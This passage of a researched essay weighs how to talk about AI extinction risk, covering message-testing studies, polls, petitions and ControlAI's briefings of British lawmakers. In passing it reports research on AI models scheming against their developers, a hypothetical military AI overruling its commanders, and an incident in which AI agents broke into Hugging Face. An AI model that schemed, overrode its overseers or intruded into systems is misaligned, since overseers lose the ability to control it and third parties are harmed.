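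Before and after reading, participants answered questions, including whether humans might lose control of AI. The human-like wording made little or no difference. Hou's team measured this with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the results. When they combined the results for both technologies, the evidence favoured "no effect" on 12 of 13 outcomes, including loss of control, and was inconclusive on the other.

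Another 97 people read unaltered articles about catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards they were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and trusted safety testing less. Their answers about testing were about 37 times as likely if views had changed as if they hadn't. The evidence was inconclusive on whether their views about humans losing control had changed. Evidently, people can think worse of AI in general after reading warnings without clearly becoming more convinced of the central claim. However, this part of the study had no control group, and the questions about losing control differed before and after the reading, which may have hidden a small change.

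Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style, but their study is a limited test of whether plain and philosophical wordings do equally well. The main packets were neutral explanations and didn't argue that AI was dangerous. The team also excluded people who got fewer than 7 of 9 comprehension questions right. This made sense for their purpose, but it means the study can't show whether more people understand plain wording, which is the main advantage claimed for it.

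No published experiment appears to have compared plain and philosophical wordings of the same claim about extinction. Such an experiment would need two texts of about the same length, with the same steps and conclusion, and a control group that read about something else. Researchers could ask participants to repeat the argument in their own words to see who had understood it. Participants could then read a news story saying that a company had fixed the bad behaviour mentioned in the text. Defenders of the philosophical version think the belief it produces would survive that kind of news, and a second survey a few weeks later could check this.

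It would need far more people than Wilson had. A common rule of thumb, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is

people per group ≈ 16 × (spread of answers ÷ difference)²

If estimates of the risk typically vary by about 25 points around the average, a study needs about 1,100 people in each group to detect that one wording raises them by 3 points more than the other. With 25 in each group, it could detect the difference only if it were at least 20 points. Wilson paid $125.71 for the 80 participants he recruited online, or about $1.57 each. At that rate, three groups of 1,100 would cost about $5,200, though a longer survey would cost more.

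## Extinction or nearer harms: what moves the public to act

Campaigners who want laws on AI need people to do something, such as sign a petition, write to a representative or change their vote. Getting people to agree with a warning is easier. Rethink Priorities showed Americans the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023, and 59% agreed while 26% disagreed. Yet in March 2026 a San Francisco protest against the race to build AI drew at most a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. ("Normies" are ordinary people, as a subculture sees them.)

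To find out why some people rejected the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement, the pollsters put it to a new group of 1,101 Americans and asked them to explain their answers. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the explanations of the 342 who disagreed. Some people gave more than one reason.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
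| AI won't cause extinction | 23% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 22% |
| People will keep AI under control | 9% |
| AI brings benefits | 9% |
| AI isn't intelligent, conscious or independent enough | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% |

The most common reason is that other priorities matter more, which a person can believe while also thinking AI is dangerous. The statement partly prompted this reply by mentioning pandemics and nuclear war. One person wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad." But many people brought up climate change, which isn't in the statement. Among people younger than the median age, 43% said other priorities mattered more, compared with 28% of older people.

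One of the people who said "not yet" had written a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that 39 years later we were still here. Another couldn't get Siri to take dictation reliably. The researchers were struck by how many people treated AI's present weakness as reason enough not to worry now. A speaker could answer that preparation takes a long time, without claiming that superintelligence is close.

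Only about ten people dismissed the danger as science fiction, an objection many advocates dread. But the sample wasn't representative of the country, and Rethink Priorities warns that the reasons people give may not be the ones that moved them.

### How high AI ranks

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants the public to care about responsible AI, surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues, who use the survey in their paper, report that people who weren't prompted ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

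Polls from 2026 suggest that AI has moved up the public's list of worries. In June, GZERO Media (2026) reported that AI ranked above immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries as a worry in a Public First survey of rich countries and others such as Brazil, India and Nigeria. *UK Compass*, based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 British adults, concludes that views on AI increasingly shape how people vote. But these polls covered different countries and asked different questions from Seismic's, so they can't show how much AI's salience has risen.

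Someone who ranks AI among her top concerns may be thinking of her job rather than extinction. Transformer reports that in Seismic's survey, existential risk came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group.

Sources disagree on whether fear of losing control of AI has fallen. Trippenbach and colleagues write that concern held steady at around 60% in various polls. A forum post from mid-2026 says Seismic found that it fell from 67% to 36% in two years. But Seismic did its fieldwork only once, in June 2025, so the earlier figure would have to come from another poll. The claim that concern held steady has a similar weakness, since it relies on two different polls, a British government survey from 2023 and Seismic's survey of five countries.

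Differences in wording could easily produce a gap like this. If a pollster asks people directly whether they are concerned about losing control of AI, 60% might say yes. If she gives the same people a list and asks for their main concerns, perhaps 36% would choose loss of control. Pollsters would have to ask similar samples the same question at least twice to establish either trend.

### Eighteen messages in order

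In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tried to find out which subjects would make Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each of 1,063 people answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling.

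Jobs came first, children also did very well, and existential risk came last. According to the abstract, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but in the results section it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth out of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

This method is called maximum difference scaling, and a simple way to score it is

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

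Each of the 18 messages appeared about 3,500 times, which is more than enough to rank them. But a campaigner can't tell from the scores whether any of them works, because every question produces one "most" and one "least", so some messages must score below zero however good they all are.

Suppose four messages would raise the share of people willing to sign a petition by 12, 10, 9 and 8 percentage points. If people judge the messages accurately, they will always pick the last one as least compelling, and it will score −1, the lowest possible. It would also score −1 if the increases were 4, 3, 2 and 0 points, even though a campaigner would want to use it only in the first case.

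People also had to guess what would move them to act, and the study didn't measure whether they did. The team's focus groups give a reason to doubt those guesses. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw losing one as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position. So jobs, the theme that came first, may still prompt few people to write to Congress.

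Each theme also had only three messages. One of the mental health messages, in which somebody says that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled down the theme's average. Without it, people picked the other two as most compelling about as often as least compelling. A differently written message about extinction might also have done better, though the team argues that the theme mattered more than how it was presented.

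The team has a stake in the result. The Seismic Foundation, which employs two of the four authors, tries to get the public engaged with AI, and the Centre for Future Generations, which employs another, promotes the paper on its website. The team also chose the themes, wrote the messages, and recommends that campaigns begin with nearer harms. The ranking may still be right, but these are reasons to want someone else to repeat the test.

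### A trial with a real petition

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, applied for funding on Manifund, a site where donors support research projects. Its application described a "mobilization gap" between people's concern about AI and their willingness to act. The Lab proposed showing people different harms from AI and measuring what they intended to do and whether they took a real step, such as signing a petition.

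The resulting trial, from March 2026, had 3,467 British participants. The design and results described here come from a technology founder's forum summary, not from the Lab's own report. The Lab assigned people at random, registered its plans in advance, and scored each harm on an index of willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end.

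The gap between 100 and 14 sounds enormous, but its size depends on how the Lab built the index, which the summary doesn't explain. Imagine that 26.5% of people who read about nothing in particular signed the petition, along with 30% of those who read about the environment and 27% of those who read about extinction. If 0 stands for the first group and 100 for the second, extinction scores

(27 − 26.5) ÷ (30 − 26.5) × 100 ≈ 14

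A difference of three percentage points could therefore look overwhelming, though the real difference may be much larger than that. The summary doesn't break the signatures down by harm either, so it isn't clear how far the petition supports the ranking. The summary also misdescribes one of the psychological causes that Trippenbach's team proposed, which is a reason to be careful with its other details.

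Both rankings put extinction last, but otherwise they don't match well. Jobs came first in the American test and well below the environment in the British one. The American test had no environmental messages. In the British test, the Lab had a category for harm to relationships but apparently none for children who form attachments to chatbots, a subject close to one that did very well in America. A campaigner who copies the winner of either study may therefore miss a stronger message that the study didn't test.

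The summary also reports that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. That is a correlation, since the Lab randomly assigned what people read, not how angry it made them. People who already want to fight the AI companies may be both angrier and readier to sign. Other evidence comes from Stefan Leach of Lancaster University and his colleagues, who analysed 1.2 million posts on X that linked to nearly 25,000 petitions. According to Neuroscience News, posts that expressed moral outrage got more likes and reposts but no more signatures, while posts about helping others or belonging to a group did bring in more signatures. Both findings could be right, because Leach's study looked at anger in posts, not in readers.

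The founder thinks the trial matches what happens in real campaigns, and says that about 300 people came to PauseAI's biggest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against a data centre in one small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison isn't fair, because joining a march in London takes much more time than signing a petition.

The figure of 300 is also uncertain. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer's account of taking part, describes "thousands" at a London march on 28 February that PauseAI organised with two other groups. If this was the same event, perhaps the 300 were only PauseAI's own supporters, or one of the counts is badly wrong. If thousands came, that might support the founder's argument, since the volunteer says the march was about the use of AI in general and describes marching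 as a mother and a creative worker.

### Why might extinction do badly?

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological causes, which they infer from research on other subjects. They admit that they have no direct evidence that these causes affect how people respond to AI.

According to terror management theory, people who are reminded of their own death protect themselves by clinging to their self-esteem and existing beliefs. One argument based on this theory is that a sentence like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" sets off this defence, so people notice the message and then dismiss it.

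The theory's findings have been hard to replicate. In a well-known 1994 experiment, American students preferred an author who praised the United States to one who criticised it, and the preference was stronger among those who had first written about their own death than among those who had written about something else. Many Labs 4 repeated the experiment in 17 laboratories with about 1,550 people and failed to find the effect, even where the original researchers had given advice. Defenders of the theory replied that some of the laboratories had tested too few people. One failed replication doesn't refute the theory, but it does make the theory a weak basis for advice on how to talk about AI.

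The studies of AI messages don't fit the explanation very well either. In Johanna's experiment at Oxford, the frightening article raised readers' assessment of the risk more than the hopeful one did, when it should have raised it less if people defended themselves by dismissing frightening messages. Readers did find the frightening article less credible, which could be a mild form of the same defence.

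Trippenbach's team also has to explain *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that they say changed opinion. They answer that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions had lived through the bombing of their own cities. This is a good explanation of why nuclear war felt real, but it also means that the avoidance of death explains little, because a film about nuclear war reminds viewers of death at least as forcefully as a sentence about AI.

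Their next suggestion is that people misjudge exponential growth. Suppose an AI system can do tasks that take a person one hour, and the length of task it can manage doubles every six months. Five years is ten doublings, so it would then manage tasks of

2¹⁰ = 1,024 hours

which is about half a working year. Someone who expected it to gain another hour every six months would predict 11 hours. People make this kind of mistake even when they are highly educated and know about it. It could help explain the answer "not yet", and why a story like *AI 2027* feels unrealistic to many readers.

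But large job losses also depend on AI improving quickly, and jobs came first in the team's own test. Some people who expect slower progress understand doubling but doubt that it will continue.

The last suggestion is that people have no personal reference point for extinction by AI. A parent can imagine a child confiding in a chatbot, but nobody has seen a machine take over the world. The suggestion draws on research into what psychologists call the self-reference effect. That research is mostly about memory, and shows that people remember information better when they have related it to themselves. Trippenbach's team stretches this to cover whether people engage with a political message at all.

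This seems the most plausible of the three. In the Rethink Priorities comments, people said that other threats were happening and the threat from AI wasn't. Social Change Lab's trial reportedly found that people were more willing to act when the harm was happening now, and when they were concerned for others, especially those they felt responsible for. Concern for others isn't quite self-reference, though, since a person can act for a stranger's child.

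A danger that hasn't happened yet can also hold people's attention. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study of several stories about harm from AI, most of them from news reports. The most compelling was an invented story, set in the future, about one identifiable victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. Having a particular person to care about may matter more than whether the event is real. But the story describes one death rather than extinction, and it sounds more like misuse of AI than loss of control.

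Two simpler explanations are possible, and neither ranking study tested them. Many people may not believe that AI will kill everyone, and so sensibly do nothing about it. Others may believe it but see nothing useful to do. By contrast, residents who object to a data centre know which meeting to attend and can tell whether they have won. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that warns the public about extinction, told Transformer that the task is "persuading people that they can make a difference", not persuading them that superintelligence is bad. A study could test the second explanation by showing people an extinction message and giving half of them a specific bill to support.

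### Do extinction stories distract people from present harms?

People who work on nearer harms have often complained that talk of extinction draws attention away from those harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If this complaint is right, a speaker who leads with extinction does some damage even when she persuades nobody.

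Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to search for a convenient result afterwards.

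Participants worried much more about immediate risks than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Hoes said in a University of Zurich press release that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present problems.

The result also counts against the idea that people simply shut out the thought of extinction, since the headlines did raise their concern. But reading a few headlines in a survey isn't like following the news for years. And a participant can say she is worried about two things without having to choose between them, whereas a parliament has limited time and a foundation has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, similarly treats the experiments as evidence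 against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, political agendas and regulators' attention.

The institutional version of the complaint depends on several further claims. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) lays out some of them, including that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, and that this hype and investment distract from harms AI is causing today. The paper suggests a simpler history, in which ChatGPT brought in the investment, which then made people worry about extinction. Even if the talk had attracted money, people wouldn't necessarily have done less about present harms. So this version of the complaint is unproven, but Hoes and Gilardi haven't refuted it.

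According to Transformer, the AI safety community has long feared that taking up the public's everyday concerns would keep extinction risk out of any law that eventually passed.

### What to say first

People who favour starting with nearer harms think that concern about those harms can lead to action on extinction. Sherman's main concern is extinction, but he told Transformer that campaigners have to "take side roads to get to the destination". The article describes an imaginary family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about new AI rules at work, a company is building a data centre behind the local school, one child spends hours on ChatGPT, and another wants to leave college for a construction job. A campaign that talks about all four issues could reach the family through any of them.

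Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First makes a more political argument, that Congress will deal with AI one way or another and organised groups that turn up will shape what it does. If people who fear extinction have no allies, he says, lawmakers will leave their concerns out. He doesn't think that people who worry about jobs and surveillance reject the risk of extinction: "It doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet."

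Trippenbach and colleagues describe how laws about nearer harms might help. They discuss the suicides of young people who had confided in chatbots, including Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents sued OpenAI after his death. Google searches for "AI regulation" had been close to zero until these stories appeared in August 2025, although Google's figures are relative to the busiest period, so a large spike makes earlier interest look small. A law responding to such a death might require companies to test systems before release, submit to independent audits, protect whistleblowers and accept liability. Regulators could later use the same powers against more catastrophic risks.

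A narrow case has led to a broad law before. The death of Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old who had seen harmful material on Instagram, helped bring about the Online Safety Act, which covers far more than the posts she saw. But a regulator that checks what a product shows to children may not have the power or staff to examine what a company is training inside its data centres. California's 2025 AI laws include one on companion chatbots and another that requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The second is much closer to what people who fear losing control of AI want, and passing it didn't depend on passing the first.

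Trippenbach's team admits that the plan could get no further than symbolic bans or age limits for chatbots, which would calm the public without giving regulators much power. It could also provoke an industry backlash. The team thinks that campaigning on everyday harms is necessary but not enough, and that someone has to deliberately connect those harms to broader laws.

The commentator Anton Leicht doubts that this would work. He told Transformer that a movement which tries to address everyone's concerns may drop extinction altogether. Demands that draw crowds, such as a ban on new data centres, don't necessarily make good policy. He thinks the AI safety community's main assets are its experts' credibility and most people's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. Trippenbach's team cites Leicht to support its view that a movement focused only on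 AI safety is a bad idea, but he also objects to a broad one.

To illustrate his objection, suppose an organiser who fears extinction rallies a town against a data centre because of its noise and water use. The company moves the project to another county and trains the same system there. Or suppose parents demand protection from companion chatbots, and the company adds an age check. Both campaigns get what they asked for, but neither affects the danger the organiser cares about most. Before choosing a nearer harm to campaign on, she could ask whether the easiest remedy for it would also make losing control of AI less likely.

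Nate Soares would tell her to state her real fear, as he urged the other guests to do at the dinner with the elected official. His account of SB 1047 suggests that otherwise, a lawmaker who believes a safety bill exists to stop deepfakes may agree to an amendment that removes everything except the part about deepfakes.

Honesty matters whatever the results. A resident who joined a campaign over his electricity bill may feel used when he learns that its leaders mainly fear human extinction, and opponents will gladly point this out. The guests at Soares's dinner presumably thought they were being tactful, and most people don't tell a stranger their worst fear right away. But tact becomes misleading when the speaker lets the listener leave with a wrong idea of what she wants and why.

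A speaker can begin with a nearer harm and still be open about extinction. The Engagious script moved from current problems to emerging ones and then to catastrophe, so listeners heard about the worst danger within a few minutes. Sherman says publicly that extinction is his main concern. A speaker could tell a parent, "I worry about what these chatbots do to kids. I also worry that the same companies are building something nobody will be able to control, and that it could kill us." The parent can then decide whether to support the speaker on one issue, both or neither.

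Anger is a problem for campaigners on both extinction and nearer harms. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about existential risk from AI. The article in Transformer suggests that such an attack may have been foreseeable, because people had raised the alarm before building a movement that gave frightened listeners something lawful to do. One attack can't establish that, and the article also notes that decades of climate warnings haven't led to the violence one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people. Campaigners on nearer harms often rely on anger at billionaires, and many people who cheered the attack online seemed to have little interest in extinction.

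Speakers can quickly go too far, as Sherman did. The Center for AI Safety hired him to lead its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips spread of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the technology down.

The right opening also depends on how many people a campaign needs and how much it asks of them. Both ranking studies reported averages across large groups. Suppose a message about jobs persuades 30 people in 1,000 to sign a petition and none to do more, while a message about extinction persuades 10 to sign and two of those to volunteer every weekend for years. The jobs message is better for a campaign that needs signatures, but a campaign that needs organisers should talk about extinction. Trippenbach's team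 notes that early warnings of mortal danger moved people in AI safety to act, and suspects that these people are unusual. A small group of such people can still achieve a good deal, as ControlAI has with British parliamentarians.

In an article for Waging Nonviolence (2025), Social Change Lab argues that a movement needs more than the right subject, including leaders, compelling stories, money and media attention. It notes that Geoffrey Hinton's warning about the end of humanity made the news, but the coverage didn't last. The Lab thinks AI safety hasn't yet found a leader like Greta Thunberg. If it does, people may respond to that leader in ways that a survey of anonymous messages couldn't have predicted.

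## Briefing lawmakers

A lawmaker who hears that AI could kill everyone can propose a law, unlike most people. But she also has dozens of other causes to spend time on, and journalists may ask her to defend whatever she signs.

Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, Leticia García Martínez briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians for the campaign group ControlAI. Just over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for small tasks such as help with a speech. An MP typically has three to five staff, many busy with constituents' problems, and some peers have none. Staff filter what reaches the member, but hardly any have time to study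 AI.

Members told García Martínez they liked having somewhere to ask "silly questions". Fear of looking foolish also affects what they say afterwards. If members back a campaign, somebody will ask them why, and García Martínez points out that they can't reply that some nice people made a compelling pitch. Members who can't explain the argument in their own words will be reluctant to speak about it.

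### Forty-five minutes

García Martínez wrote to members without an introduction and kept writing until they answered. She says nobody was angry and some thanked her. Meetings lasted about 45 minutes, and two people from ControlAI usually attended.

García Martínez advises against opening with "AI poses an extinction risk", because the lawmaker will ask how, and a campaigner they have never met lacks the standing to convince them. She starts instead with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023 and hands over the list of signatories. Lawmakers scan the names, and some notice Bill Gates. When a lawmaker seems disturbed that the people building AI signed it, García Martínez says she felt the same and had asked herself why they were concerned.

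Her explanation follows from that question. She tells them "AI is grown, not built," and briefly explains how training differs from ordinary programming. She quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who guesses that people may now understand 3% of how these systems work. It's hard to say what the 3% measures, but an engineer would find it harder to contradict than "nobody understands". She adds that companies are now building agents, which act with little instruction, as well as tools. She waits until then to bring up research in which AI models schemed against their developers, along with an article about it in *The Times*. Members usually ask to keep her press cuttings.

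She does not use the gorilla or paperclip examples. She compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which companies must show to be safe before the public uses them, and asks why AI should be different. One difference is that engineers can test a bridge by checking that it carries several times the expected load, while nobody has an equivalent test for a system more capable than its examiners. A member might think she was asking for a safety certificate, when the same standard would currently amount to a ban on superintelligence. García Martínez has the more practical worry that the comparison will divert the member into talking about bridges.

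### "That is what boards are for!"

Some members and staff found it hard to believe that today's chatbots could lead to anything dangerous. One staffer said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" García Martínez jokes that one robot doing a backflip does more to change their minds than any polished pitch.

Others suspected that company heads were exaggerating to attract investment. She answers that scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton have given the same warning, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak publicly. Some members were defeatist, saying that governments hadn't even managed to remove videos of suicides from the internet. She agrees, and uses that failure as a reason to act before a technology is released.

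One parliamentarian was sure that a company's board would stop any system that posed unacceptable risks. García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always work perfectly. This is a weak reply, since extinction could be very unlikely even if boards are imperfect. She could have used her own explanation of neural networks instead, because a board can't stop a danger it doesn't know about.

Members also assumed that a scheming machine would have to be conscious or evil. She answers that it may simply have worked out that doing what its developer intends isn't the best way to reach its own long-term goals. She uses this philosophical version of the argument to answer a question instead of opening with it.

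### Extinction, in somebody else's words

García Martínez thinks lawmakers deserve to hear what campaigners really believe, including about extinction. One in three of the lawmakers she met supported a statement worded that strongly, though other people had told ControlAI that none would.

The statement is cautiously worded. An assessment posted on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author quotes it in full. The statement first reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called for extinction risk to be a global priority. They did call for this, whether or not they are right. It then praises specialised AI for helping science and medicine, warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

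A member can sign this statement without saying that she thinks AI might kill anybody. Signing a statement that used the word "extinction" still took some courage in early 2025, but if a journalist laughed, she could reply that she was quoting Nobel Prize winners.

ControlAI is blunter when it speaks for itself. *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, by ControlAI founder Andrea Miotti, states the risk in its title and calls for a worldwide ban. The headline on the group's campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, attributes the claim to experts but describes the risk as "on par with nuclear war". That goes further than the 2023 statement, which only named nuclear war as another risk of a similar kind.

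The legal texts that came out of the campaign use the language of security. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an "AI security or operational emergency". Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that Sobel's later bill to ban superintelligence defines it as AI that can seriously damage the UK's security by getting round or disabling the human authorities responsible. The definition describes loss of control but doesn't mention extinction.

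### Counting signatures

In March 2026, Andrea Miotti published ControlAI's results from December 2024 to January 2026. The group had briefed more than 200 parliamentarians and won the support of more than 110 in the UK, including about half of those it briefed there. It also took credit for two House of Lords debates on superintelligence and extinction risk. By 5 May, it had 125 British supporters.

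These figures are easy to misread. The 200 seem to include about 50 lawmakers in Canada and Germany, and some British supporters never had a briefing. ControlAI says it has briefed more than 100 "members of Congress and staff" since mid-2025, but by lgonza's count from spring 2026, only 18 were members. Briefing staff can still be useful. García Martínez found them franker than their employers about what they hadn't understood, and their questions helped her improve the pitch.

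lgonza's assessment compares the British campaign with eight others and concludes that it was among the fastest and most efficient. It isn't independent. Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff helped found, and ControlAI supplied data and commented on the draft. The authors disclose all this and invite criticism.

The comparison flatters ControlAI by counting peers and members of the devolved legislatures, whom some of the other campaigns didn't count. Of its 125 supporters, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two Houses, so about 46 were MPs. Counting only MPs gives a different picture:

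| Campaign | MPs | Months | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | about 46 | 16 | 2.9 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 | about 66 | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 | about 12 | 7.3 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 42 | 9.8 |

But the other campaigns had big advantages. Boris Johnson signed the People's Pledge within ten days of its launch, and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs for the Big Ask. ControlAI had about three people lobbying British parliamentarians and no contacts when it began. lgonza found only one sitting legislator anywhere who had previously signed a statement on AI extinction risk, the American congressman Ted Lieu. Although 46 MPs isn't a record, it is a good result for such an unfamiliar subject.

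lgonza also rates ControlAI's request as a "high" commitment, a category whose example is publicly backing specific legislation. But the statement names no bill. When Sobel proposed his amendment, 11 MPs co-sponsored it. An amendment doesn't need many sponsors, so this doesn't show that the others would have refused, but it was a more demanding request than the statement.

### Was it the wording?

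ControlAI's record disproves the prediction that lawmakers would never sign anything that mentioned extinction. It is much weaker evidence that stating the risk plainly works better than other approaches, because no comparison group heard a different pitch.

The members who accepted a meeting may also have been unusually open to the message. lgonza's figures imply that the UK has about 1,400 parliamentarians, and ControlAI had held just over 160 meetings by May 2026. Even if each meeting was with a different person, nearly nine in ten parliamentarians had never had a briefing from ControlAI.

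Many of the supporters weren't won over in a meeting. lgonza reports that 48.5% of politicians who hadn't already backed the campaign did so after a meeting. With 160 meetings, that would be about 78 people, leaving roughly 47 of the 125 who signed by email or before the meeting began. The assessment attributes only five to ten signatures to emails from constituents. Some of the others may have signed because they recognised a colleague's name on the list. This could also help explain why the success rate rose from a third to a half, although García Martínez also kept revising her pitch.

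Personal contact may matter more than any sentence in the pitch. García Martínez recommends learning members' names, smiling, speaking slowly and asking about their concerns. She doesn't think charm is enough, but ControlAI's figures don't show how much of the effect comes from charm and how much from the argument.

She also briefed lawmakers with nobody present to argue the other side. Members told her that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks. ControlAI mostly didn't reach ministers. lgonza counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and industry or its supporters over about fifteen months, and roughly one with ControlAI.

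ControlAI could test the wording by randomly choosing whether to open each meeting with extinction or national security. García Martínez advises keeping 80% of a pitch the same and experimenting with the rest, but she judges the results by watching when members take notes. A proper test would need many meetings. Even with 80 of each kind and a success rate near 50%, ControlAI could reliably detect only differences of about 22 percentage points or more.

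Public opinion surveys can't show how lawmakers will respond to a briefing on extinction risk. When researchers asked the public which messages would move them to act, extinction ranked last, but those people weren't in a meeting with someone who had a statement ready for them to sign.

### In front of the cameras

A witness at a legislative hearing has less control over the conversation. Other witnesses may disagree, and each member has a few minutes to ask about whatever matters to her.

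In July 2023, Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei testified to a US Senate subcommittee. Russell's written summary had six points and named extinction in the fifth, after the history of AI, the opacity of neural networks, the speed of progress and the potential benefits. He then returned to the history of AI, going back to a summer workshop in 1956. A senator who read all of it would have understood the reasons for concern better than a lawmaker who had seen a list of names, but reading it would have taken much longer.

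The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, said the word he kept hearing from the public was "scary", and that "the science-fiction image" of a machine out of control held people's attention. He told the witnesses that their testimony in a way reinforced those fears. He thought the fears needed an answer, and he wanted a new regulatory agency. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, listed his priorities as workers, children, consumers and national security, and the questioning moved on to where AI companies get their chips. Blumenthal said of calls to pause AI development, "I don't think it's gonna happen."

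Nearly three years later, Senator Bernie Sanders complained that there had been "no serious discussion" of the threat in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). Blumenthal's subcommittee had discussed it at length, though the discussion produced no law. At the same event, the physicist Max Tegmark shortened the gorilla comparison to one line, telling listeners to go to the Washington Zoo and ask who is in the cages.

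*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Dave Min's office, describes a roundtable that a House subcommittee held with executives and academics in April 2026. Members asked about chatbots handling government data, faked pornography, the war with Iran and how to attract AI firms to their districts. One Republican worried that a military AI might refuse to kill on moral grounds. He was describing a machine that overrules the people in charge of it, which is an alignment problem, though he probably didn't think of it as one.

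Then Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel thought "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us," though he also wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. A lawmaker in one of ControlAI's briefings would have had to come up with Atkinson's objection herself.

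### September 2026

Lawmakers' interest jumped in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning about extinction. Within days, Republicans and Democrats proposed new agencies, kill switches and a special session of Congress. Republican senator Ted Cruz called it "scary stuff" on daytime television. "This is the first time most politicians have actually heard from a researcher," a policy adviser said in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

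Researchers had in fact been testifying since at least 2023, and ControlAI had visited more than 90 congressional offices. If the adviser is right about how it felt to politicians, an insider who quit his job after a real incident reached more of them in a week than years of hearings and briefings had. But the briefings may have made some of them readier to listen, and may also have influenced the bill that Sobel introduced on 8 September. That was the same week as Coxon's warning, so ControlAI must have drafted the bill beforehand.

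The experts had become more concrete too. The day before Sobel introduced the bill, Russell told an audience in Westminster that included some MPs to expect a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! "Çernobil boyutunda felaket" uyarısı geldi* reports that his examples included the coordinated sabotage of power grids or financial systems. He said that without regulation such a disaster was the best case, and the alternative was an irreversible loss of control in which people had no say in whether they survived. In 2023 he had explained the science before he got to extinction, but this time he began with a disaster that MPs could picture and had good reason to prevent, whatever they thought of superintelligence.

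Later that month, Sanders arranged a briefing at which Geoffrey Hinton told members of Congress that they might have only a year left to put safeguards in place, according to Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*. A deadline that short gets attention, but like the date in *AI 2027*, it may count against the warning if it passes without incident. Ted Lieu described recent events as a science-fiction scenario that had really happened, whereas Blumenthal had been talking about an image in 2023. Lieu was convinced long before the briefing, so his reaction isn't evidence that it changed minds.

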